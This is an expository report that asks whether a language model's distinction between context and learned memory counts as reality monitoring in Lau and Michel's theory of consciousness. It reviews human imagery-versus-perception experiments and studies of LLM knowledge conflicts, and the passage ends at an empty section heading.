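# Context versus parametric memory as a reality-versus-memory distinction in language models

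## What reality monitoring theory requires and what a language model offers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw an answer from two places. One is the context, which is all the text that the model has received or written so far in the current exchange and can read while it produces the next piece of text. The other is parametric memory, which is information that training has stored in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and that the model can produce without finding it in the context. Several groups of researchers have found that a model's internal activity differs depending on which of the two supplies the answer. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel have built a theory of consciousness on a similar distinction. On their perceptual reality monitoring theory, a perception is conscious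 when a mechanism marks it as reflecting the world now, rather than as imagined, remembered or produced by noise. This raises the question of whether the difference inside language models is an instance of the one in Lau and Michel's theory.

Suppose a person looks at a red dot on a screen and later imagines the same dot while the screen is blank. Visual areas of the brain represent a red dot both times. The person should believe that a red dot is really there only the first time, and this is nearly always what happens. Now suppose a language model's prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about the capital of France. The prompt supplies "London", training has supplied "Paris", and the model may give either answer. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between context and parametric memory a knowledge conflict.

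In both examples, one system has an external and an internal source of information and must arrive at a single result. This similarity does little to establish that a language model meets the requirements of reality monitoring theory.

### How a transformer uses its context and its weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Write x(i, l) for the vector at token position i as it enters layer l. Leaving aside some rescaling, the layer does this:

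x(i, l+1) = x(i, l) + A(i, l) + M(i, l)

Here A is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and M is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a relevance score for each position it can reach, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions accordingly. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score s for every token t in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

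p(t) = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. So whatever a model writes becomes part of its context one step later.

In the example, the word "London" appears earlier in the prompt. An attention head can carry information about it to the final position, where it raises the score for "London". "Paris" does not appear in the prompt, so if its score rises, it is because components shaped by training respond to "capital" and "France" by adding something that favours "Paris". Both routes depend on the weights, since training also gave the heads their ability to copy. Context and parametric memory therefore differ in where the information behind a particular answer came from.

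Two research methods, probes and interventions, matter for the rest of this report. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the values its components take during a run) to find out what information they carry. An intervention is a change that researchers make to the activations during a run to test whether they affect the output. If a probe separates context from memory almost perfectly, researchers can tell the two apart, but the model may not use the difference. An intervention gives stronger evidence because it can show that the activations affect the answer, though activations can do so without representing where the answer came from.

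### From sensory signals to stubborn beliefs

Lau and Michel's theory is a higher-order theory of consciousness. Such theories distinguish first-order representations, which represent the world, from higher-order representations, which represent the system's own representations. Activity in visual cortex that stands for a red dot is a first-order representation. Higher-order theorists reason that nobody consciously perceives an apple while being totally unaware of perceiving it, and they explain this awareness by a higher-order representation. In Lau and Michel's theory, that representation keeps track of how far to trust the senses.

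In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel describes three ways the brain can represent something that is not there. Neurons fire spontaneously, and face-selective neurons can fire as fast with no face in view as when one appears. Visual neurons also hold information during a memory delay. If an experimenter shows someone five objects and then distracts them for ten seconds, activity in visual areas still carries information about what the objects were and where they were. Finally, an expected stimulus can activate its own representation before it arrives. A creature that believed whatever its sensory neurons signalled would do badly, so Michel argues for a gateway between perception and cognition that lets similar neural events have different consequences.

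That gateway is the reality monitor, which Michel also calls the discriminator. Some signals don't reach it because they are too weak or too brief, or because they come from cells that aren't directly connected to it, such as the ganglion cells of the retina. The signals that do reach it have either an external or an internal cause. Those with an internal cause are noise or top-down activity, which higher brain areas send back to sensory areas, as in imagery and expectation.

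Signals are not labelled by source, so the monitor has to rely on cues. Michel thinks the main cue is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current sensory activity departs from the average level of noise. To use it, the monitor has to estimate that level, or at least assume one. Another cue is whether the person controls the signal. A signal that changes with a person's intentions is probably self-made, although people also control much of what they perceive by moving their eyes. Predictability may help too, since involuntary internal signals are mostly less predictable than signals from outside.

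None of these cues is reliable on its own. In *Perceptual reality monitoring*, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) found exceptions to all of them. Some people have extremely vivid mental imagery and still experience it as imagined, while very faint stimuli can still seem real. Intrusive images after trauma escape voluntary control, yet people correctly recognize that they come from within. Imagined scenes should be predictable because they come from an internal model, but the outside world is predictable too, since it obeys physics and objects in it do not pop in and out of existence. The review concludes that some further mechanism has to weigh the cues together. One way to study how it does so is to run experiments in which people judge whether they saw or imagined a faint pattern.

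The monitor's output is the most distinctive part of the theory. Michel borrows the idea of a pointer from computer science. A pointer is a symbol that refers to the address where information is stored. If a machine stores today's date at address 100, a pointer to 100 refers to the date without containing it. If activity at neural address 101 signals a red dot, the monitor outputs a pointer to 101 together with a verdict on how reliably the signal there represents the world at present. The output would mean roughly "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This is a higher-order representation because it is about a state of the system, but only the first-order state represents the redness and roundness.

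The pointer goes to whatever part of the system forms beliefs, which follows it to the representation of the red dot. If the verdict is favourable, the system is strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot out there. Michel describes this disposition as stubborn because it persists even in someone who has learned on good authority that there is no dot.

On this view, a person consciously represents a feature when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to the state that represents it. Michel imagines a case in which activity in someone's visual system signals a red dot but, because of a malfunction, never engages the monitor. That person is not aware of seeing a red dot or inclined to believe there is one, though they may see it unconsciously. Imagination is a slightly awkward case because mental images can be conscious too. A pointer with the verdict "internally generated"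 would seem to cover them, but Michel's account is mostly about perception, and the favourable verdict is the one that leads to belief.

Michel acknowledges that the theory does not explain why conscious experiences feel the way they do. To explain this, he adds a second theory, on which red looks the way it does because of how easily a person can discriminate it from green, orange and other colors. Lau, in *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, also holds that the nature of the first-order representations matters for the quality of experience. So even if a language model had a good reality monitor, that would not settle the quality of its experience, if it had any.

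The word "discriminator" comes from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces fake samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposed that brains learn about the world in a similar way. For a given sample, the best possible discriminator assigns the probability p_real / (p_real + p_sim) to its being real, where the two terms are the sample's densities under the real and the simulated stream. When the generator is perfect, the two densities are equal, so the probability is one half for every sample and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Gershman suggested that perceptual experience corresponds to whatever content the discriminator classifies as real. That would explain why people in a wallpapered room seem to see the pattern in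 detail at the edge of vision, where the eye resolves very little, but have no experience of seeing the wallpaper behind them, however sure they are that it continues. Gershman rightly called his own discussion of such matters "rampantly speculative". Michel credits adversarial networks with inspiring the theory, but his account does not depend on how the monitor acquired its skill. This matters for language models because they learn mainly by predicting the next token, which involves no discriminator, so any reality monitor they have arose as a by-product.

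Most of the evidence for the theory in humans comes from cases that a monitor with wrong assumptions would explain. When sensory neurons are more excitable just before a trial, people more often report stimuli that were not there, and their confidence rises even where their accuracy does not. Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues found in 2012 that injecting noise into visual cortex lowered accuracy and raised confidence. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, respond correctly to things they deny seeing. Michel suggests that the damage reduces both noise and signal, and that a monitor still tuned to the old noise level filters out the weakened signals. In other experiments, tiny projectors on contact lenses hold an image fixed on the retina. Such images usually fade from view, as expected if the monitor discards signals that move with the eye.

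These findings fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations. A shift in how much activity a person requires before saying "yes" would produce some of the same results without any representation of reliability. For the fading images, adaptation alone is the obvious alternative, though Michel cites a review that found it insufficient. A signal and the assessment of that signal can vary separately, so anyone looking for a reality monitor in a language model has to look for the assessment too.

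Nothing in the theory restricts it to brains. Following Lau, Michel describes a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general system for forming beliefs. When the discriminator marks activity in the red sensor as reflecting the world, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that something red is present, even if it has contrary information. It could report that it knows nothing red is there but still has the urge to believe otherwise. Michel tentatively suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious artificial system would look like. The robot has a discriminator by stipulation, but researchers would have to find one in a language model.

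### The older problem of where a memory came from

Psychologists first used the phrase "reality monitoring" for how people distinguish memories of events in the world from memories of events that originated in the mind. It was the title of Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's 1981 paper on the subject. Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977), in *Fact and fantasy*, had already observed, crediting John Locke, that memory should contain information about both kinds of event. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, later presented a framework for source judgements in general, which also covers questions such as whether a news story came from the radio or television.

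The central claim of that framework is that memories have no labels showing their origin, so people infer it from a memory's features, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Monitoring what is real*. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to preserve more of the mental work that went into them. Neither feature is conclusive, so people make mistakes, especially when the perceived and imagined events were alike. In one study, people who imagined words in another speaker's voice were more likely to later claim to have heard that speaker say them.

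Garrison and colleagues tested the same idea with 45 participants and familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Some pairs were complete, and in others participants had to supply the missing second word. Participants then said the pair aloud or went over it silently. A few minutes later, they judged whether the second word had come from the experimenter or from themselves, or whether the pair was new. They were less accurate about source for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had read, and less accurate after silent thought than after speech. Inner speech resembles heard speech more than it resembles print, so the first result is what we would expect if similar sources are easier to confuse. Participants also mistook their own words for the experimenter's more often than the reverse.

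The 2022 review by Dijkstra and colleagues separates the two kinds of monitoring by their timing. Perceptual reality monitoring is judging in the moment whether a current experience reflects reality or imagination. The older kind is judging afterwards whether a remembered event happened. The vocabulary is unsettled, and Gershman keeps "reality monitoring" for memory and calls the judgement about present stimuli "reality testing". Lau and Michel's theory is about judgements of present experience. A man who remembers a daydream as a real conversation has got its source wrong, but the daydream may not have seemed real at the time.

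It is unclear which of these a language model's situation resembles. The timing is closer to the perceptual kind, since the model has "London" and "Paris" available at once and has to answer immediately. But the materials fit Johnson's framework better, because a prompt is much more like something told than something seen. In *Brain Mechanisms of Reality Monitoring*, Simons, Garrison and Johnson (2017) count both what a person has experienced and what someone else has told them as external. Garrison and colleagues raise the possibility that the same processes help people tell where their knowledge and beliefs came from, which might also cover a learned fact such as "Paris". However, Johnson's framework is not a theory of consciousness, so a model could do well on every test of source monitoring in Johnson's sense and still lack what Lau and Michel require.

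### Why a single system needs a monitor

A mind that can imagine needs a monitor only under a certain condition, which *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) states most clearly. Someone might imagine turning a couch to work out whether it will fit through a door. This is useful only if the imagined couch behaves as the real one would, so the imagining has to draw on what the brain has learned from seeing and moving things.

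The brain could make it impossible to confuse imagination with perception by keeping a complete second copy of its perceptual system for imagining. But it would have to duplicate everything it had learned about how things look and behave, which is a very inefficient use of neurons. Copying only the representations needed for the task into a separate workspace would take fewer neurons and also avoid confusion, but it would leave behind the learned connections that make a simulation run. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game, which preserves the state of play but can't show what happens next. The remaining option is to run simulations in the perceptual system itself. Brain imaging and, more recently, recordings from single cells indicate that people do this. Reusing the perceptual system gives imagination the full benefit of perceptual learning, but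 it creates the problem of telling imagination from reality.

People sometimes need to imagine fine detail, not just rough spatial outlines, so detail doesn't reliably mark a perception. After food poisoning, for example, it helps to avoid other foods that look or taste similar, and a general category such as "fish" is too coarse for that. A top-down control signal doesn't reliably mark imagination either, because images can come to mind unbidden and attention exerts top-down control over perception. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several factors and adjusts to the task.

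The argument depends on the brain using shared machinery for perception and imagination. A computer that stores camera footage in one folder and rendered animation in another can tell them apart by folder, without examining the images for signs of their origin. The question is whether a transformer also uses shared machinery for context and parametric memory, or keeps them separate as the computer does.

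A transformer partly combines what it reads with what it recalls and partly keeps them apart. The same weights interpret the prompt and recall facts, and at the final position "London" and "Paris" add to the same vector in the residual stream and compete in the same list of scores. But each earlier position keeps its own vectors, and an attention head can return to "London" for as long as the exchange lasts. A transformer might therefore separate the two sources by position, in which case the argument from reuse would not show that it needs a monitor. However, information that a head has already moved to the final position does not automatically carry a record of its original position. The architecture alone is not enough to determine whether a transformer needs a monitor.

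### Five conditions

Together, these works suggest five conditions that the difference between context and parametric memory would have to meet to count as reality monitoring in Lau and Michel's sense. The list is an interpretation of their arguments and does not appear in any of the works. Someone else might reasonably divide the conditions differently.

1. Matching origins: one source is present contact with the world, and the other is the system's own simulation, recall or noise. This follows Michel's sorting of the signals that the monitor receives.
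2. Shared code: both sources produce the same kind of representation in the same system, so that the system can confuse them. This is the premise of the argument from reuse.
3. Origin signal: something inside the system varies with the source when the content is the same. A monitor without any such signal would have nothing to go on.
4. Internal monitor: the system itself, and not only an outside observer, uses that signal to represent the status of the representation. In Michel's version this is the pointer with its verdict.
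5. Belief control: the monitor's verdict governs what the system takes to be so, and does so stubbornly.

Matching origins may be the hardest requirement, though it looks easy. A prompt comes from outside the model, at least to begin with, but the context also includes the model's own earlier output. Once the model has written "Paris" from memory, that word is part of the context too. A sentence in a prompt may also be false, out of date or part of a story, and reading it is not the same as perceiving France. In the red dot example, the person should believe the external source, whereas in the capital of France example, the model gets the answer wrong if it follows the external source. Most objections to the analogy start from differences like these, including the objection that recalling a learned fact is not much like imagining a scene.

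The architecture provides a thin form of shared code, since "Paris" in the prompt and "Paris" in the weights both raise the score of the same token. The argument from reuse needs a stronger form, in which a fact the model has read and a fact it has recalled take a similar form well before the final scores, at a stage where later components could treat one as the other.

Origin signals are probably the easiest thing to find and the easiest to overrate. Copying a word from the prompt and recalling a fact are different computations, so it would be surprising if they left identical traces, but the model may not use the difference. In the brain, according to a 2022 review by Dijkstra and colleagues, signals from the eye enter the primary visual cortex through its middle layers, while the feedback that produces imagery ends in the deep layers. An anatomist could in principle use that difference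 to identify a signal's source, but it would not follow that the person's brain does so. Origin signals are also hard to isolate in a knowledge conflict, because the two sources support different answers. A probe that seems to detect the source may be detecting "London" as against "Paris", or the oddity of a false sentence. A clean comparison would keep the answer the same and vary only its source.

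A model has an internal monitor only if some later part of it takes the origin signal as input and produces information about the answer's status, as well as the answer itself. Researchers can help test for this by altering the origin signal, leaving the content unchanged, and checking whether the model treats that content differently. Changing the model's answer from "London" to "Paris" would not be enough, because strengthening one route or weakening the other can do that without any representation of reliability.

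Belief control raises the question of what a language model believes. Its output is a poor guide, since a model may write "London" because the prompt has set up a game. A more specific test is whether the belief persists after it is corrected. Suppose a user adds that the sentence about London was a mistake, and the model switches to "Paris" with no trace of the earlier claim in its activations. That would look like ordinary reasoning from text. The model would be more like Michel's robot if its activations still represented London as the capital while its output denied it.

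Even in people, it is unclear how much the monitor controls. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming, yet the dream still feels real. Someone who has taken a drug may know that it is causing a hallucination and find the hallucination no less vivid. Dijkstra and colleagues take such cases to show that believing something is real and experiencing it as real can occur separately, and their 2022 review leaves two explanations open. A higher-order monitor could produce both the belief and the experience, through an automatic route and a deliberate one. Alternatively, sensory processes alone could produce the feeling of reality, with the monitor responsible only for the belief. The second explanation would count against Lau and Michel's views. It would also mean that a monitor in a language model that met all five conditions would explain how the model keeps track of its sources, but would not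 be evidence that anything seems real to it.

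## People judging whether a faint pattern was seen or imagined

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a particular place on a wall. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of her participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images, and some said they would have thought the objects were real if they hadn't known they were imagining them.

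Perky's result suggests that people discount a real signal when it matches something they are imagining. Segal and Fusella, whose work Gershman describes, later found that imagery made people less sensitive to faint stimuli, but other researchers found that it could help people detect them. One difficulty is that participants who notice a real picture will then look out for more. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each participant only one critical trial.

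### One critical trial per person

Participants looked at flickering visual noise on their own computers and imagined a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. After each trial they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. The first nine trials showed only noise. On the tenth, a real grating gradually appeared until it was just about detectable. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining (the congruent condition), and for others it was perpendicular to that (the incongruent condition). Participants rated their imagery again, and the researchers waited until after this rating to ask whether there had been a grating on the screen.

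Dijkstra and Fleming recruited 400 people and kept 272, of whom 146 were in the congruent condition. They excluded 73 people who could barely tell the two tilts apart in a later test, which is reasonable, since people who can't see the grating can't mistake it for imagery. They also excluded 36 people who reported the wrong tilt, which is more debatable. Someone who imagines one tilt and reports it as real while the screen shows the other has made the kind of mistake under study.

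The experiment compared three models. Write X for the strength of the signal from the screen, V for the strength of the imagery, and P for the quantity that a person compares with a threshold before answering "real". Leaving out a weighting factor, the models are:

- Source separation: P = X
- Perky effect: P = X − V
- Source mixing: P = X + V

The first model predicts that what people imagine doesn't affect whether they judge the grating real. The second predicts that matching imagery makes them less likely to judge it real, and the third, the mixing model, predicts that it makes them more likely to. The mixing model also predicts that people who answer "real" will report more vivid imagery, because if they have access only to the sum of what they see and imagine, a real grating should make their imagery seem more vivid.

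The results favoured mixing. In the congruent condition, 41% of people judged the grating real, against 25% in the incongruent condition. Congruent participants who answered "real" had rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, against 2.16 for those who answered "imagined". The Perky model predicts the opposite, because strong imagery should suppress the grating and lead people to answer "imagined". In the incongruent condition, the difference in vividness was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

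Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment, with a final sample of 339, to rule out the possibility that participants were surprised by the grating and mistakenly rated its vividness instead of that of their imagery. No grating ever appeared during the imagery trials, and they kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had reported one anyway. These participants rated their imagery on that trial at 2.80, compared with 2.29 for everyone else. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) had already found in three experiments that imagery made people more ready to report a matching grating whether or not they expected one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that someone who has imagined the same stripes nine times might report them because they have come to expect them.

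These experiments meet the matching origins condition by design, because one source is a pattern on a screen and the other is the person's own imagery. The results also support the shared code condition, because it would be hard to explain why seen and imagined stripes affect judgements about each other if they took different forms in the brain.

### How vivid imagery produces a false "real"

In their simulations, Dijkstra and Fleming set the threshold at 2.5 and the average strength of a grating at 1. The table uses those values, leaves out random variation, and compares two hypothetical people whose imagery has strengths of 1.8 and 2.7. The sum is for the tilt the person is judging.

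| Situation | Imagery | Grating | Sum | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imagery, no grating | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Imagined (correct) |
| Ordinary imagery, matching grating | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | Real (correct) |
| Ordinary imagery, perpendicular grating | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Imagined (wrong) |
| Vivid imagery, no grating | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | Real (wrong) |

In the third row, the imagery contributes nothing because it adds to the signal for the other tilt. The second and fourth rows have almost the same sum, although there is a grating in only one of them. A system that keeps only the sum cannot tell these two cases apart. Dijkstra and Fleming think such mistakes are rare in daily life simply because imagery is usually much weaker than perception.

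This gives the origin signal condition some support, but the signal is poor. Even when the content is the same, strength varies with the source on average, but it fails to indicate the source whenever imagery is strong or the stimulus is faint. The participants had a better clue, since they knew they were deliberately imagining stripes, but apparently they did not use it to discount what they saw.

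The model predicts the direction of the differences better than their size. Its threshold equals the average strength of imagery, so about half of the participants shown no grating should have answered "real", but only about 12% of the second sample did. A higher threshold would fix this. The results for people with generally vivid imagery, judging by their ratings on the nine earlier trials, are harder to explain. In the second experiment, people who reported a nonexistent grating had more vivid imagery than those who didn't (2.78 against 2.24), as the model predicts. But in the congruent condition of the first experiment, people who dismissed the real grating had more vivid imagery than those who didn't (2.48 against 2.11). If the two signals are added and the sum is compared with one fixed threshold, vivid imagery should make people more likely to answer "real" in both experiments. Dijkstra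 and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to choose a threshold that separates the two sources. That may be right, but the model would then need an account of how people choose their thresholds.

David Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary, but Thomas Reid thought this was nonsense. *Imagery*, a review of work on the Perky effect, partly agrees with Reid. It argues that vividness cannot be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. Stripes in visual noise are possible and offer few other clues, so the experiment may make the strength of an appearance look more important than it usually is.

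### Confidence in mistaken judgements

A person who says "yes, there was a grating" more often while imagining one may be getting a stronger signal, or may just be demanding less evidence. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, cannot separate these possibilities from yes-or-no answers alone. It describes performance by two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

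H is the proportion of gratings that the person reports, F is the proportion of empty trials on which they report one, and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes gratings from noise. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to say yes. Adding the same amount of imagery to every trial lowers c exactly as a more relaxed standard for saying yes would.

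Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, therefore asked people how confident they were. In blocks of 24 trials, participants tried to detect a grating while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. Unlike participants in the 2023 study, they knew that real gratings would appear. Imagining the same grating lowered the criterion from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment (102 people) and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second (111 people). It did not reliably change sensitivity in either experiment.

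People who realize that imagery makes them say yes too readily should trust their "yes" answers less. Suppose that without imagery someone says yes when the evidence exceeds 0.2, feels confident in a "yes" above 1.0, and feels confident in a "no" below −0.6. Imagery lowers the first cut-off to 0. Someone with no insight into this will shift the other two by the same amount, to 0.8 and −0.8, leaving them equally far from the first. Someone with full insight will leave them at 1.0 and −0.6, so the upper gap will exceed the lower one by 0.4. Dijkstra and colleagues estimated this difference at −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). Both are close to zero, the value expected with no insight. Simpler comparisons of the ratings were less conclusive, but in the second experiment people were more confident in their "yes" answers when imagining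 the same grating.

This favours the view that imagery adds to the signal, because confidence changed as it would if people were getting more evidence. Yet participants had some awareness of the effect. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked them how imagining the same grating had affected their answers. The average response was 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant much more likely to report a grating. These responses did not correlate with the size of each person's effect or with their confidence during the task.

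People knew about the bias but went on trusting the biased answers, which looks like the stubbornness that belief control requires. However, they may have worked out the bias only when asked about it. Also, as Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge, the question of whether there was a grating on the screen could be about what people believed or what they seemed to see. They cite an experiment in which participants were told how a visual illusion worked and then asked about the two separately. Participants corrected for the illusion when saying what they believed was on the screen, but not when saying what they saw.

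In the 2023 study, participants practised telling real gratings apart after the critical trial, then answered the original question again. In the experiment with no grating on the critical trial, 204 of the 339 people changed their answer, and 89% of the changes were from "imagined" to "real". So about 180 people, more than half of the sample, now said that a screen of pure noise had contained a grating. Dijkstra and Fleming think that the practice taught participants that real gratings were common in the study and hard to see. Judgements that change this easily are weak evidence for a perceptual verdict that resists change, but they do not refute the idea, because the later answers may reflect reasoning about a fading memory.

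### Brain areas that track the judgement

Recordings from single neurons support the shared code condition more directly than judgements can. Neuroscience News reported that in a study of patients with implanted electrodes, 40% of the neurons that responded to a face or object fired in the same pattern when the patient later imagined it. The overlap does not seem to extend to all stages of perception. According to Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026), brain scans indicate that imagination arises at later stages of processing, where the brain represents whole scenes, words and events instead of raw sensory input. People could still confuse imagining with seeing if the monitor draws on those later stages.

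In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) looked for the monitor's input and output. Judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual cortex on the underside of the brain. Fluctuations in that activity predicted, trial by trial, when people would confuse imagination with perception. A frontal brain network encoded the yes-or-no judgement. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, activity in the anterior insula, which lies folded beneath the frontal lobe, rose along with activity in the fusiform gyrus, as if it were reading out a signal of reality.

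This is the best evidence here for an internal monitor. A strength signal in one region and a verdict in another is roughly the arrangement that Lau and Michel's theory requires, and Lau reads it this way. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, a commentary by Nakamura and Lau (2025), describes higher brain regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. But a smoke alarm also compares a quantity with a threshold, without representing how reliable its sensor is. People who have to answer yes or no will have brain activity that corresponds to their answer, whether or not any of it refers to a perceptual state as Michel's pointer does.

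Dijkstra told Scientific American that hallucinations in schizophrenia may involve problems in setting the threshold for judging something real, since the condition is associated with abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and anterior insula. If an experiment changed activity in the insula and people then accepted imagery as real while the fusiform signal stayed the same, that would suggest that the brain assesses the signal separately. For now, in their 2026 paper on why imagination needs monitoring, Dijkstra and colleagues present a prefrontal monitor as one possibility.

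Brain scans of people judging their memories show only limited overlap with these areas. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) combined nine studies with 172 participants, who had to remember whether they had perceived something or produced it themselves. Remembering self-produced items went with more activity in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, and in parts of the cerebellum and parietal lobe. It went with less activity in several other places, including the supplementary motor area and, according to the paper's text but not its results table, the left fusiform gyrus.

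The fusiform gyrus is the most interesting possible link with the perceptual experiments, but the link is tentative. Only one of the results, a decrease near the anterior thalamus, survived a strict correction for the number of brain locations tested. Most of the nine studies used words alone, and they compared memories from different sources rather than "real" and "imagined" answers to the same faint stimulus. Lavallé and colleagues did not test for overlap with perceptual judgements. People may use some of the same mechanisms for both abilities, but treating success at one as evidence of the other would be premature.

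### Judgements of reality and conscious experience

None of these experiments measured whether people were conscious of the grating. The vividness ratings come closest, and they suggest that people can be conscious of stripes they judge to be imagined. Congruent participants who answered "imagined" still rated their imagery above the bottom of the scale on average, and presumably many of them were aware of some stripes. Their answer indicated whether they thought the stripes were on the screen.

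The threshold model is compatible with Lau and Michel's theory, but it is equally compatible with the view that visual areas produce the experience without help from a monitor. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues point out that the leading higher-order theories also differ on what the reality-monitoring signal is. To separate these views, researchers would have to change the verdict while holding the visual signal constant, then find out whether the person's experience changed or only their answer.

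## What models answer when the prompt contradicts what they learned

In the perceptual experiments, people imagined one pattern while another appeared on the screen. The closest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that contradicts something the model learned in training. Researchers have tested such prompts many times since 2021, mainly because companies connect models to search engines to answer from current documents, and this fails if a model ignores the documents and repeats what it learned. Most of the experiments measure only answers, so they can't show directly whether anything in the model keeps track of sources. But they show how strongly the prompt influences a model's answers, which is relevant to the belief control condition.

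### Building a knowledge conflict

Researchers first ask the model a question with no supporting text. They then write a passage that supports a different answer and ask again with the passage in the prompt. Without the first step, they couldn't tell a model that gives up a learned answer from one that never had an answer.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used a careful version of this method. Among other questions, they asked ChatGPT for the capital of the Kingdom of France. It answered "Paris" and added a paragraph about the city's central location and its history as a royal centre. They then replaced "Paris" with "Néma", a town in Mauritania, and had ChatGPT write a paragraph supporting the new answer. According to this paragraph, the French government's website lists Néma as the capital and the royal palace is there.

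A separate program checked that each paragraph supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own paragraph and repeated the question. If the model gave a different answer, they dropped the question, because the first answer had probably not been firm. On a set of questions about named entities, this check removed 2% to 17% of the examples, depending on the model. Finally, the model read the opposing paragraph and chose among the learned answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

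The usual score is the memorization ratio:

M = f_memory / (f_memory + f_context)

The ratio compares how often the model gives the learned answer with how often it gives the passage's answer. It excludes all other replies, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee that the model usually gives the passage's answer.

An answer learned in training counts as parametric memory even when it is wrong. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff. The passage contradicting it contained the correct answer, Otto Preminger. Following the context can therefore either correct a model's answer or introduce an error.

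### Early disagreement about how stubborn models are

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names in passages. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States entering the First World War, then asked whom the United States had fought. They tested T5, an early Google model that they had trained further to answer questions from a passage, and counted only questions it had answered correctly from the original text. After training on real Google searches, the model still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. It gave the original answer most often when a question matched or resembled one from its training, and larger versions of the model gave it more often than smaller ones.

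Swapping names in a passage can make it incoherent. Xie and colleagues give the example of a passage that describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." When the passages that contradicted their memory were coherent, models mostly followed them. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio on questions about named entities was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

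The researchers then gave the models one passage for each answer, and the ratios rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. They call this a strong confirmation bias, but the better comparison is with 50%, because any reader would give the learned answer more often after seeing a passage that supports it. On these questions, six of the eight models were above 50%, some only just, and ChatGPT was below it. The evidence is more convincing for GPT-4, which kept to its learned answer about half the time even with two passages against it and one in favour. Order also mattered a great deal for some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its learned answer came first and 83% when the opposing passage came first.

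Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, objected that fabricated passages are unrealistic. They instead gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. In one example, the model's learned answer for the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 is malaria, and the document gives cholera. Across six sets of questions, three models repeated their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The models may have been guessing when they answered wrongly, and guesses are easy to overturn, so this result doesn't show that models readily give up firm memories.

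Kortukov and colleagues found that a model given a document with the correct answer was more likely to repeat its earlier wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the document. For example, one model had wrongly answered "Beyoncé" when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and it repeated the mistake after being given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner but mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. They then added the wrong answer to the prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". On the Google search questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B repeated from 1.4% to 12.5%. The model might repeat any name placed just before the question, so confirming that memory played a part would also require inserting a wrong answer that the model had never given.

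### Tasks that require the passage, memory or both

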